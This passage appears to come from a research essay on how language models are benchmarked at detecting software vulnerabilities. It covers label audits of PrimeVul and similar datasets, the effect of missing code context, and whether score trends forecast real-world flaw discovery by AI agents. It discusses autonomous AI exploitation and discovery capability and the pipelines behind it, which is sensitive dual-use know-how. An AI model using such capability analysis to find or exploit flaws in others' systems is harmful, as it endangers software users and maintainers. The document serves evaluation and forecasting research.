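TrapEval doesn't test the best training methods. GPT-5.4 wrote TrapEval's reasoning after being given the true label, the type of flaw and the developer's commit message. This is rationalisation, the method that did so badly in Li and colleagues' comparison. TrapEval's results therefore provide little evidence about models trained on reasoning that a teacher worked out without the answer, and none about reinforcement learning.

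OpenVul's scores are harder to explain by associations with risky code. A model earns credit only for identifying the specific cause of a flaw, and it loses credit for reporting the same flaw after the fix. Associations could help it guess a likely cause, but it would tend to make the same guess for the vulnerable and fixed code. Training raised the model's net score on this test from 3.7 to 16 points.

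A later experiment in TrapEval also supports the researchers who train detectors. Huang and colleagues retrained the models on strictly matched pairs and grouped the test pairs by how similar the two versions were. Qwen3-8B, trained on labels alone, had a net score of about 13 points across about 1,600 pairs, close to ReVD's score on PrimeVul. Training on a function and its fix together can evidently teach a model to tell them apart at least some of the time.

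Within that result, the net score was about 8 points for the most similar pairs and 28 for those with the largest changes. The difference is ambiguous, because larger fixes give a model more evidence that the flaw is gone, but a detector could also score well on them by treating any extra checks as a sign of safety.

Reva could have learned the same shortcut. Its accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points in cross-validation when the training and test functions came from different projects, so it hasn't just memorised which projects have flaws. But this doesn't rule out the shortcut, because added checks look much the same in every project. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes did little better than chance when the fix had made the function shorter. Lbath and Amini don't report Reva's accuracy on fixes of this kind, which would show whether it recognises a repair that adds no code.

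## How far labels and missing context limit the score

Under the 68-model protocol, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same on PrimeVul's pairs in 2026 as GPT-4 had in 2024. Either general models have barely improved at this task, or the test can't measure the improvement. Progress could be hidden by wrong labels or by functions presented without the context needed to tell whether they are vulnerable.

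Wrong labels seem too rare in PrimeVul to explain the low scores. Missing context matters much more, though it probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Checking labels by hand

To check PrimeVul's labels, Ding and colleagues drew 50 functions at random for each of their two labelling rules. Three of them read each function alongside its fix, the commit message and the public description of the flaw, and decided by majority vote whether it was vulnerable. They judged 86% of the labels correct under the rule that labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one the commit changed, and 92% under the rule based on the National Vulnerability Database. For older automatically labelled datasets, they cite an audit that found only 25% to 60% of vulnerable labels correct.

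These samples are small, so a result of 86% on 50 functions is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 93%. Reviewers also disagree. Two security researchers relabelled 300 functions for Risse and colleagues and initially agreed on 82% of them. They found 47% of the vulnerable labels correct in Devign, another older dataset, where Ding and colleagues had found 24%.

### Checking labels by running the code

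*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used an agent running on Claude Opus 5 to audit all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. The audit relied mainly on experiments rather than on reading the code.

1. The agent rebuilds the program as it stood just before the fix and works out what the flaw might be.
2. It writes an input meant to trigger the flaw and runs the code with tools that detect errors such as out-of-bounds writes. If nothing happens, it revises the input and tries again.
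3. It runs the same input on the fixed version.
4. It confirms the label if the evidence traces a fault to the labelled function. To overturn a label, it must show that the suspect lines ran without a fault and explain from the source code why they were safe.

One fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. The agent found an input that made one of them write a byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. After the fix, the same input produced an ordinary error message. The fix only added debugging messages to the other three functions, so the agent overturned their labels.

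The table shows the percentage of "vulnerable" labels that each of the three audits found correct. The first column includes the figures that Ding and colleagues cite from the earlier audit.

| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25 | 39 | 40.5 |
| Devign | 24 | 47 | – |
| DiverseVul | 60 | 65 | 55.7 |
| PrimeVul | 86 and 92 | – | 92.2 |

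For PrimeVul, the agent confirmed 5,537 of 6,004 labels and overturned only 87. It couldn't decide most of the others. Two reviewers who didn't know the agent's decisions later examined 100 of these confirmations and agreed with 91. If that rate holds for all the confirmations, about 84% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels are supported by solid evidence.

If the other 16% of vulnerable labels were all wrong, a perfect detector would mark both versions in those pairs as not vulnerable and be scored wrong on them. It would still get 84% of pairs right, so errors in the vulnerable labels can't explain scores below 20%.

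The audit provides less evidence about the fixed versions. Zhang and Chen count a label as confirmed even if the fault persists after the fix, and they don't report how often that happened in PrimeVul. When the fault does persist, a perfect detector would flag both versions and get no credit for the pair. Somewhat reassuringly, Li and Zhong found 98% of the labels accurate when they hand-checked 50 pairs from their dataset of 2,000, which they built partly from PrimeVul.

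Wrong labels in the older datasets seem to have raised scores. When Zhang and Chen rescored five detectors trained on the original labels using corrected ones, F1 fell for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul. On BigVul, the precision of LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, fell from 91% to 47%, while its recall barely changed. LineVul had apparently learned to recognise functions that security fixes tend to change, including many that had no flaw.

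### Functions that don't contain the answer

Risse and colleagues also found that, for all 151 functions they judged truly vulnerable, a reader could not identify the flaw from the function alone. Roughly half of the flaws depended on the behaviour of another function, and most of the rest depended on what callers passed in. For example, one TensorFlow function divides by a number its caller supplies. It crashes if that number is zero, but the caller might already rule that out.

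Functions labelled safe have the same problem. The researchers took 90 of them and, for 82, devised a setting in which the function would be vulnerable. They could have done this with the repaired `save_label`, which would still crash if a caller passed an invalid address for the text.

Detectors can score well on some vulnerability datasets without finding flaws. A simple classifier given only the word counts for each function reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published detector. On DiverseVul, it reached only 11%, compared with 48%.

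The sample didn't include PrimeVul, but PrimeVul draws on both BigVul and DiverseVul, and its stricter labelling rules don't add context. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate. It showed 138 vulnerable functions to Claude Opus 4.8, with a summary of each flaw, and asked whether the function alone was enough for a correct verdict. The model judged that 99 of them (72%) required outside evidence, most often the code of a function they call.

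Risse and colleagues reached 100% partly because they required certainty. By their standard, even `save_label` depends on context, because its callers aren't shown. But a careful reader would probably flag the version without the bounds check and pass the version with it, which would get the pair right.

In other pairs, the function alone shows almost no sign of the flaw. In one PrimeVul example from the database MariaDB, the vulnerable function is a single line that always returns "true". The fix makes it return "true" only if an expression uses no tables. The flaw arises in the query optimiser, which relies on that answer to rearrange queries and can crash if the answer is wrong.

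Missing context can also cause false alarms on repaired code. Li and Zhong describe a fixed function that requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded. GPT-4o flagged the function, which was reasonable given the code it had. But the function that supplies the memory ends the program if a request fails, so the line that uses the memory never runs after a failed request.

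### The highest score a perfect reader could get

Let *u* be the share of pairs that no one could decide from the function alone. Suppose a perfect reader gets every other pair right and, being cautious, flags neither version of the undecidable ones. Its pair-correct rate is then

P-C = 1 − *u*.

This ceiling falls below 0.2 only if *u* is above 0.8. If the models read code perfectly, Grok 4.3's 18% on PrimeVul would require a *u* of 0.82, and Opus 4.8's 9% would require 0.91.

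The reader could raise its pair-correct rate to 1 − 0.75*u* by flipping a coin for each version of an undecidable pair, but its expected net score would still be 1 − *u*.

| *u* | P-C, flagging neither | P-C, flipping coins | Highest expected net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The audits don't clearly support a *u* above 0.8. Risse and colleagues' result would allow it only if every pair that requires context for certainty were also impossible to guess, and `save_label` is a counterexample. The 72% estimate gives a ceiling of 28%, and even the top of the estimate's margin of error, about 79%, is just under 0.8. The estimate also comes from a language model that performs poorly on this kind of task, and it covers vulnerable functions rather than pairs.

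Published scores also put an upper bound on *u*. If the net score can't exceed 1 − *u*, then *u* can't exceed 1 minus the best net score any model has earned from functions alone. ReVD's net score of 16 points on PrimeVul implies a *u* of at most 0.84. Grok 4.3's 22 points on Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled set, less than half of which comes from PrimeVul, imply at most 0.78. Both bounds are uncertain by a few points, and they would be too low if the models remembered some of the fixes from training.

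A *u* of around 0.8 is therefore barely possible, but it would mean that the best models already analyze single functions almost perfectly. That is hard to believe, because models often misjudge checks that are visible in the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes ranked most pairs of similar length correctly, which also suggests that the text often carries some signal about the fix.

No human score on these pairs is known. Scores from experienced reviewers given the same single functions would indicate the ceiling much better than any of these calculations.

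### What happens when models see more code

If missing context holds scores down, supplying it should raise them. Sun and Meng (2026) tested this in *DREA* on 100 pairs of Python functions from recent security fixes. Each model first judged the functions without any other code, then judged them with help from a smaller model that searched the project's files on request and reported what it found. The pair-correct rates below are percentages, and the net scores are in points.

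| Model | P-C, function only | P-C, with project | Net score, function only | Net score, with project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 42 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 | 34 | 11 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 30 | 17 | 25 |

All three models improved, but with only 100 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2's gain is the only one that is clearly more than noise.

How a model gets the context also matters. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received the whole file containing the function, its net score rose only to 16 points. When it searched the project itself, without the second model, it scored 9 points. In that setup it processed about five times as much text as it had with the second model, and it flagged 64% of the fixed functions as vulnerable.

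Some of the improvement from giving models access to the project came from lucky guesses. Sun and Meng used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each correct flag came with the right explanation. Project access doubled the number of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged, from 39 to 80, but the number it explained correctly rose only from 23 to 36. The number of correct explanations rose from 31 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 29 to 32 for GLM-4.7.

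Li and Zhong report a large gain from added context on C and C++ code. Most of their 13 models had an accuracy of 50% to 55% when given only the function. With the code of called functions, type definitions and global variables added, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% and got 37% of pairs right. The comparison is harder to interpret because the prompt also gave the true type of flaw and marked the lines involved, which a developer scanning new code wouldn't know.

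The scoring also changed, because a judge checked the models' explanations, much as in Zhu and colleagues' VulInstruct study. DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% with a great deal of help, and it is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from context.

Even with that help, models misjudged fixes they had identified. Li and Zhong examined 37 fixed functions on which DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed. The model that was wrong had missed the fix in only eight cases. In the other 29, it identified the fix but judged it insufficient. In six of its 21 errors, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right conclusion and then reversed it.

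### Context didn't help the small trained detectors

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, gave extra code to two small trained detectors. They first added the raw text of callers, called functions and global variables. They then tried a selection of the most relevant items, with security summaries written by GPT-4.1. Accuracy on PrimeVul, in percent, fell both times:

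| Detector | Function only | With raw context | With selected context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 53.2 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| UniXcoder | 56.7 | 54.2 | 55.3 |

The drops are small, and the raw-context test limited the whole input to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for context. Still, neither detector benefited from the added context on this dataset or on two others.

The team's own system, CPRVul, did much better, reaching 67.8% accuracy on PrimeVul. It is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason about a function and its selected context. Without the selection step, accuracy fell to 65.4%. Without the reasoning training, it fell to 52.5%, below UniXcoder's score on functions alone. Context seems to help only a model that can reason about how it affects the function.

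It is less clear how much of CPRVul's score depends on context, because the paper doesn't specify whether the version without the selection step was given unsorted context or none. If it was given none, context added only 2.4 points. If it was given unsorted context, the study has no score for the same trained model on functions alone to compare with.

CPRVul's results by type of flaw fit the idea that context matters, though the samples are small. Its biggest lead over UniXcoder, 79% to 52%, was on permission and access-control flaws. Programs often spread permission and access checks over several functions. On out-of-bounds writes, where the missing check often belongs in the function itself, its lead was 62% to 59%.

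### Do newer models gain more from context?

Li and Zhong found that larger models outperformed smaller ones only when the models were given added context. On functions alone, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters had about the same F1 as the full model with 671 billion. Testing on single functions can therefore hide real differences between models, as one would expect if many vulnerabilities can't be identified without code from elsewhere in the program.

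That finding concerns model size rather than age, since all 13 models came out within about a year of each other. Sun and Meng's three models are also close in age, so neither study compares an old model with a new one. Of those three, the model with the lowest net score on functions alone gained the most.

Pipelines that can search the rest of the program give some indirect evidence that newer models use context better. Claude Opus 5.5 in SBVUL scored far higher than DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, in AEGIS, but the two pipelines work differently. Running GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 on the same pairs, with and without the surrounding code, would show whether the flat trend comes from the test.

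### Asking for conditions instead of a verdict

Asking the model a different question could avoid part of the problem without adding any code. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model reports possible flaws along with the context that would make them real. A known flaw counts as found if at least one report matches it, and the patched version of the function is used to check that the report is specific to that flaw.

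For `save_label`, a good report would state that the function overflows if a caller passes more than 64 characters. That statement is true of the vulnerable version and false of the repaired one, whatever the callers do. The MariaDB function would still be difficult, because a model that had never seen the optimiser would have no reason to name the right condition.

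## What the trend says about forecasting vulnerability discovery

Function-level scores on PrimeVul's pairs can't be used to forecast when models will find vulnerabilities in real programs by themselves, because they haven't risen in step with that ability. The scores show no dependable trend across release dates, and they were still close to chance when agents were already finding real flaws without help.

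### Six scores in order of release

The table lists six general models by release date. The first two scores are the chain-of-thought results from Ding and colleagues, and the other four come from Cichoń and Dmitruk. Net scores are in points, with 95% margins calculated from the pair outcomes.

| Model | Released | Pairs | Net score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 564 | 0.7 | ±2.8 |
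| GPT-4 | 2023 | 564 | 4.6 | ±3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 200 | 14 | ±6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 200 | 7 | ±4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 200 | 5 | ±5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2026 | 200 | 14 | ±6 |

A straight line fitted to these scores rises by 2 points a year, if Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 are treated as spring 2026 releases. The scores are widely scattered, so the 95% range for the slope runs from about −2 to +6 points a year. At 2 points a year, the line would reach a net score of 50, or 75% balanced accuracy, in about 2046. It would reach that score in 2032 if the slope were +6, but never if it were −2.

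Even the small rise may not be due to the models. The largest increase is between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, where the table also switches to a study that used a different prompt and allowed much longer answers. Among the four models from that study, the fitted line falls by 3.6 points a year, but four scores this noisy are too few to establish a decline.

The slope also depends on choices that a forecaster could reasonably make either way. Adding DeepSeek-V3.2, a December 2025 model that scored −3 in the same study, cuts the slope from 2 points a year to 1.2. Dating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by the versions tested, both from January 2024, raises it to 2.4.

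The apparent trend depends on which set of pairs is used. On VulnPatchPairs, another collection that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, the newest models pulled ahead. Opus 4.8 scored 10 points and Grok 4.3 scored 9, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 2 each.

The fitted line also can't account for changes in which code a model can access. In autumn 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 39.5 points on PrimeVul pairs in SBVUL, the pipeline that lets a model search the rest of the program. The line wouldn't reach that score until about 2041.

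### What agents did in the meantime

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) collected more than 50,000 sources for *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of what language models had achieved on real software. They rated four tasks separately: finding a flaw, confirming that a suspected flaw is real, writing a fix and checking a fix. Their autonomy scale follows the one used for self-driving cars, and each level depends on how much of the work a person still does.

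| Level | What the system does | First shown for finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | – |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | – |
| A2 | Carries out the steps a person specifies | 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | 2024 |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help | June 2025 |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods | July 2026 |

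A second scale rates correctness, the share of delivered results that are right. At C0 most results are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 most are right. C2 requires an expert's success rate, or about 90% if nobody has published one. C3 requires the same rate on code that experts and automated tools had already examined for years.

The trend line through the PrimeVul scores gives a typical mid-2025 model about 9 points, which is a balanced accuracy of 54%. Around that time, an agent called XBOW was submitting reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. The companies judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. Lbath and colleagues rate this result as A4 at C1. In August, another agent reached C2 on Android apps, with 97% of its reported flaws confirmed.

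In October 2025, Google reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. By then, agents had found, confirmed and repaired real flaws without human help, though the PrimeVul scores had shown no sign that this was coming.

Some of these dates are based on developers' reports. When Lbath and colleagues kept only results with checkable details or independent confirmation, the date for finding flaws at A4 moved from June to August 2025, and the date for checking fixes moved from October 2025 to September 2026.

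The ratings also involved judgment. Language model agents read the sources and proposed the levels. When two of the researchers first scored 16 cases, they agreed with the agents on only 10. They then tightened the rules and reviewed every entry, and agreement on the highest level rose to 15 of 16.

The survey records the best demonstration so far, while a PrimeVul score is an average over a fixed set of functions. An agent can therefore reach A4 by succeeding on some programs, even if it would fail on most others. The correctness scale covers only what the agent reports, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed.

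### Twice as many disclosures

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities, from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled between January and October 2026. The share of entries rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase came from language models. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder. That is a minimum, since most entries name no tool. The rest of the increase could also reflect more people searching or changes in what organisations choose to register. Six organisations accounted for two thirds of the increase.

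Two details suggest that AI played a large part in the increase. Entries that companies and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8 times, while those from third parties such as outside researchers grew 1.6 times, so the increase was largest where the finder had full access to the code. Among flaws whose age could be established, organisations also reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, even though people had already had a decade to find them.

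### A clear gain in exploiting flaws, less clear in finding them

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and progress in one can hide a lack of progress in the other. The research group Epoch AI assessed them separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its review of the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

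Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code where the best models weren't already near the maximum score, so it looked at disclosures from 21 notable organisations. The number of high and critical vulnerabilities they disclosed was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

Part of that apparent leap may reflect spending, which jumped at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in code someone has picked out is easier than finding it in a large program.

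The best test of what Mythos Preview adds may be curl, a heavily audited data transfer library that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it had found more advanced problems than the earlier tools.

Lbath and colleagues are more positive about the same model and rate it C3, because independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Both assessments can be right, because a high confirmation rate shows that the reports were reliable but not that an older model would have missed the flaws.

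### How a cheap test changes the arithmetic

Agents can find real flaws despite weak function-level scores partly because they can read the whole program, choose where to look and run the code to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a model flags 70% of the vulnerable functions and 50% of the safe ones. That 20-point difference is about as good as the best general models' results on Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled pairs. The model would flag 14 vulnerable functions and 4,990 safe ones. Only one flag in 357 would be correct, too few for the list to be usable.

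Now let the model test each flag by running the program on an input meant to trigger the flaw, as Zhang and Chen's agent did when it audited PrimeVul's labels. Suppose this test succeeds for half of the real flaws and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. The agent would then report 7 real flaws and about 5 false ones. The odds that a report is real are

(20 / 9,980) × (0.7 / 0.5) × (0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 1.4,

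or 58%. The first look multiplies the odds by 1.4, and the test multiplies them by 500.

The table compares this model with a coin flip and with testing every function. The success rates are made up for illustration.

| First look | Functions tested | Real flaws reported | False reports | Tests per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5,004 | 7 | 5 | 715 |
| Coin flip | 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |
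| None, test everything | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

A coin flip would have a net score of zero, but half of its final reports would still be real. The model's 20-point advantage mainly saves computing time. In such a system, better testing can matter far more than better function-level judgment, and function-level benchmarks don't measure testing.

For `save_label`, the agent would trace where labels enter the program and supply one longer than 64 characters. If an earlier function shortens long labels, no error occurs and the agent rules out the suspected bug. The test has to start from the program's normal input, because calling `save_label` directly with 200 characters would cause an error even if no user could trigger it.

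A test also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If one run has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of finding it at least once. Without a test, those runs would also accumulate false alarms.

This could explain why Epoch AI saw a clear gain in exploitation but not in discovery. A model that is better at triggering flaws is also better at ruling out false suspicions. Curl's maintainers and Cloudflare noticed that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the model's skill at building exploits.

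The same mechanism may explain the large differences in the quality of AI-assisted reports. Lbath and colleagues cite confirmation rates from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. They don't establish how many of the rejected reports came from people who had skipped such a test.

Running the code helps more with some kinds of flaws than others. The right tool reports an out-of-bounds write when it happens, but a program with a missing permission check may run normally while showing a user someone else's files. To notice that, the agent has to know who should be allowed to see them. Judgment from reading the code matters more for flaws like this, and for code that the agent can't build or run.

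### A test on short snippets that did improve

Scores did rise on one test of short code snippets. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) took 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C#, averaging 19 lines, from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. They ran four conventional scanners on the snippets, then checked the most promising warnings by hand.

In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 confirmed issues (56%) and fixed 17 (53%). In September 2025, on a larger set of 56 issues, GPT-4.1 found 46, GPT-5 found 44 and Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 (about 80% each). The three models fixed between 75% and 79%.

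The two sets differ, but 28 issues appear in both. Of those, GPT-4o found 16, GPT-4.1 found 23, GPT-5 found 21 and Opus 4.1 found 22. With so few issues, none of the three gains over GPT-4o is statistically significant by itself. But all three newer models found the same 8 of the 12 issues that GPT-4o missed, so the improvement is probably real.

The gain Belozerov and colleagues found doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat PrimeVul scores, because their test measures only how many known issues a model finds. They didn't count false alarms, although 66 of the 114 files they gave the newer models had no confirmed issue. Their prompt required the models to find security issues. One file had a single harmless line that printed a fixed message, and all three models reported several problems in it. Some of the gain could therefore come from the newer models flagging more code, whether or not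 it is vulnerable, which wouldn't by itself improve a net score on PrimeVul.

The snippets may also have been easier. People discussing a short piece of code in a chat often paste in everything needed to understand it, and Belozerov and colleagues counted only issues that at least one conventional scanner had flagged. Newer models may therefore have improved at recognising visible, familiar mistakes without improving much at judging functions that depend on the rest of a program. Counting alarms on the 66 files without confirmed issues would show how much of the gain comes from skill.

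### Time horizons

Many forecasters now track the length of tasks that models can complete. They estimate how long each task would take a human expert, have models attempt the tasks, and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes an early estimate from June 2025 that put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate on the institute's own tasks. Lyptus Research tested models alongside ten security professionals and put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling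 every six months, safety researchers find*.

All three groups found rapid growth but disagreed about its speed. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time, months | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 5 | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, from 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
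| Lyptus, from 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |

Unlike the PrimeVul scores, these series at least all move in the same direction. They are still a rough basis for a forecast, since AISI's estimate of annual growth doubled in three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

AISI's tasks have also become too easy to measure the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without that cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

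The main problem for forecasting discovery is that most of these tasks combine finding a weakness with exploiting it, so the horizon can lengthen even if models improve at only one of the two. The same applies to the hardest tasks in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, where the success rate rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular averaged results across different models and set-ups over time, so better tools may account for part of the increase.

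### Known flaws and confirmed reports

Other benchmarks use real vulnerabilities from the past. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of one of 1,507 old flaws and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the repaired one. This resembles a PrimeVul pair, but CyberGym checks the answer by running the code, so a model gets no credit for a lucky guess. Because the model is given a description of the flaw, the benchmark doesn't test whether it can find one by itself. Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated because the best models cause some crash in at least 95% of cases, though not always through the intended flaw.

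Planting flaws in real programs tests whether AI systems can search for vulnerabilities, and the organisers know how many there are to find. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. A count of real discoveries can't give a detection rate, because the total number of flaws is unknown. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because people design them to be discoverable.

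Confirmed reports avoid that problem because maintainers have checked that each flaw is real and previously unknown. They come closest to what a forecaster wants to predict. But the number of them depends on how much money and computing time people spend searching, and on how quickly maintainers can respond. Of 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, only 165 had led to a fix by November 2026.

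Some forecasters combine several kinds of evidence instead of extending a single trend line. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models of how AI could increase cyber risk. The estimates in them come from experts and, as an experiment, from language models simulating experts. This approach can include factors that no benchmark covers, but the results are tentative and depend on the experts' judgment.

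A more direct test of discovery would give old and new models the same tools and budget, have them search the same programs, and count confirmed flaws per dollar. That would separate the effect of better models from the effect of higher spending, which the 2026 disclosure figures can't do. The programs would need to include flaws made public only after the models were trained, so that remembering an old fix wouldn't count as finding a new flaw.
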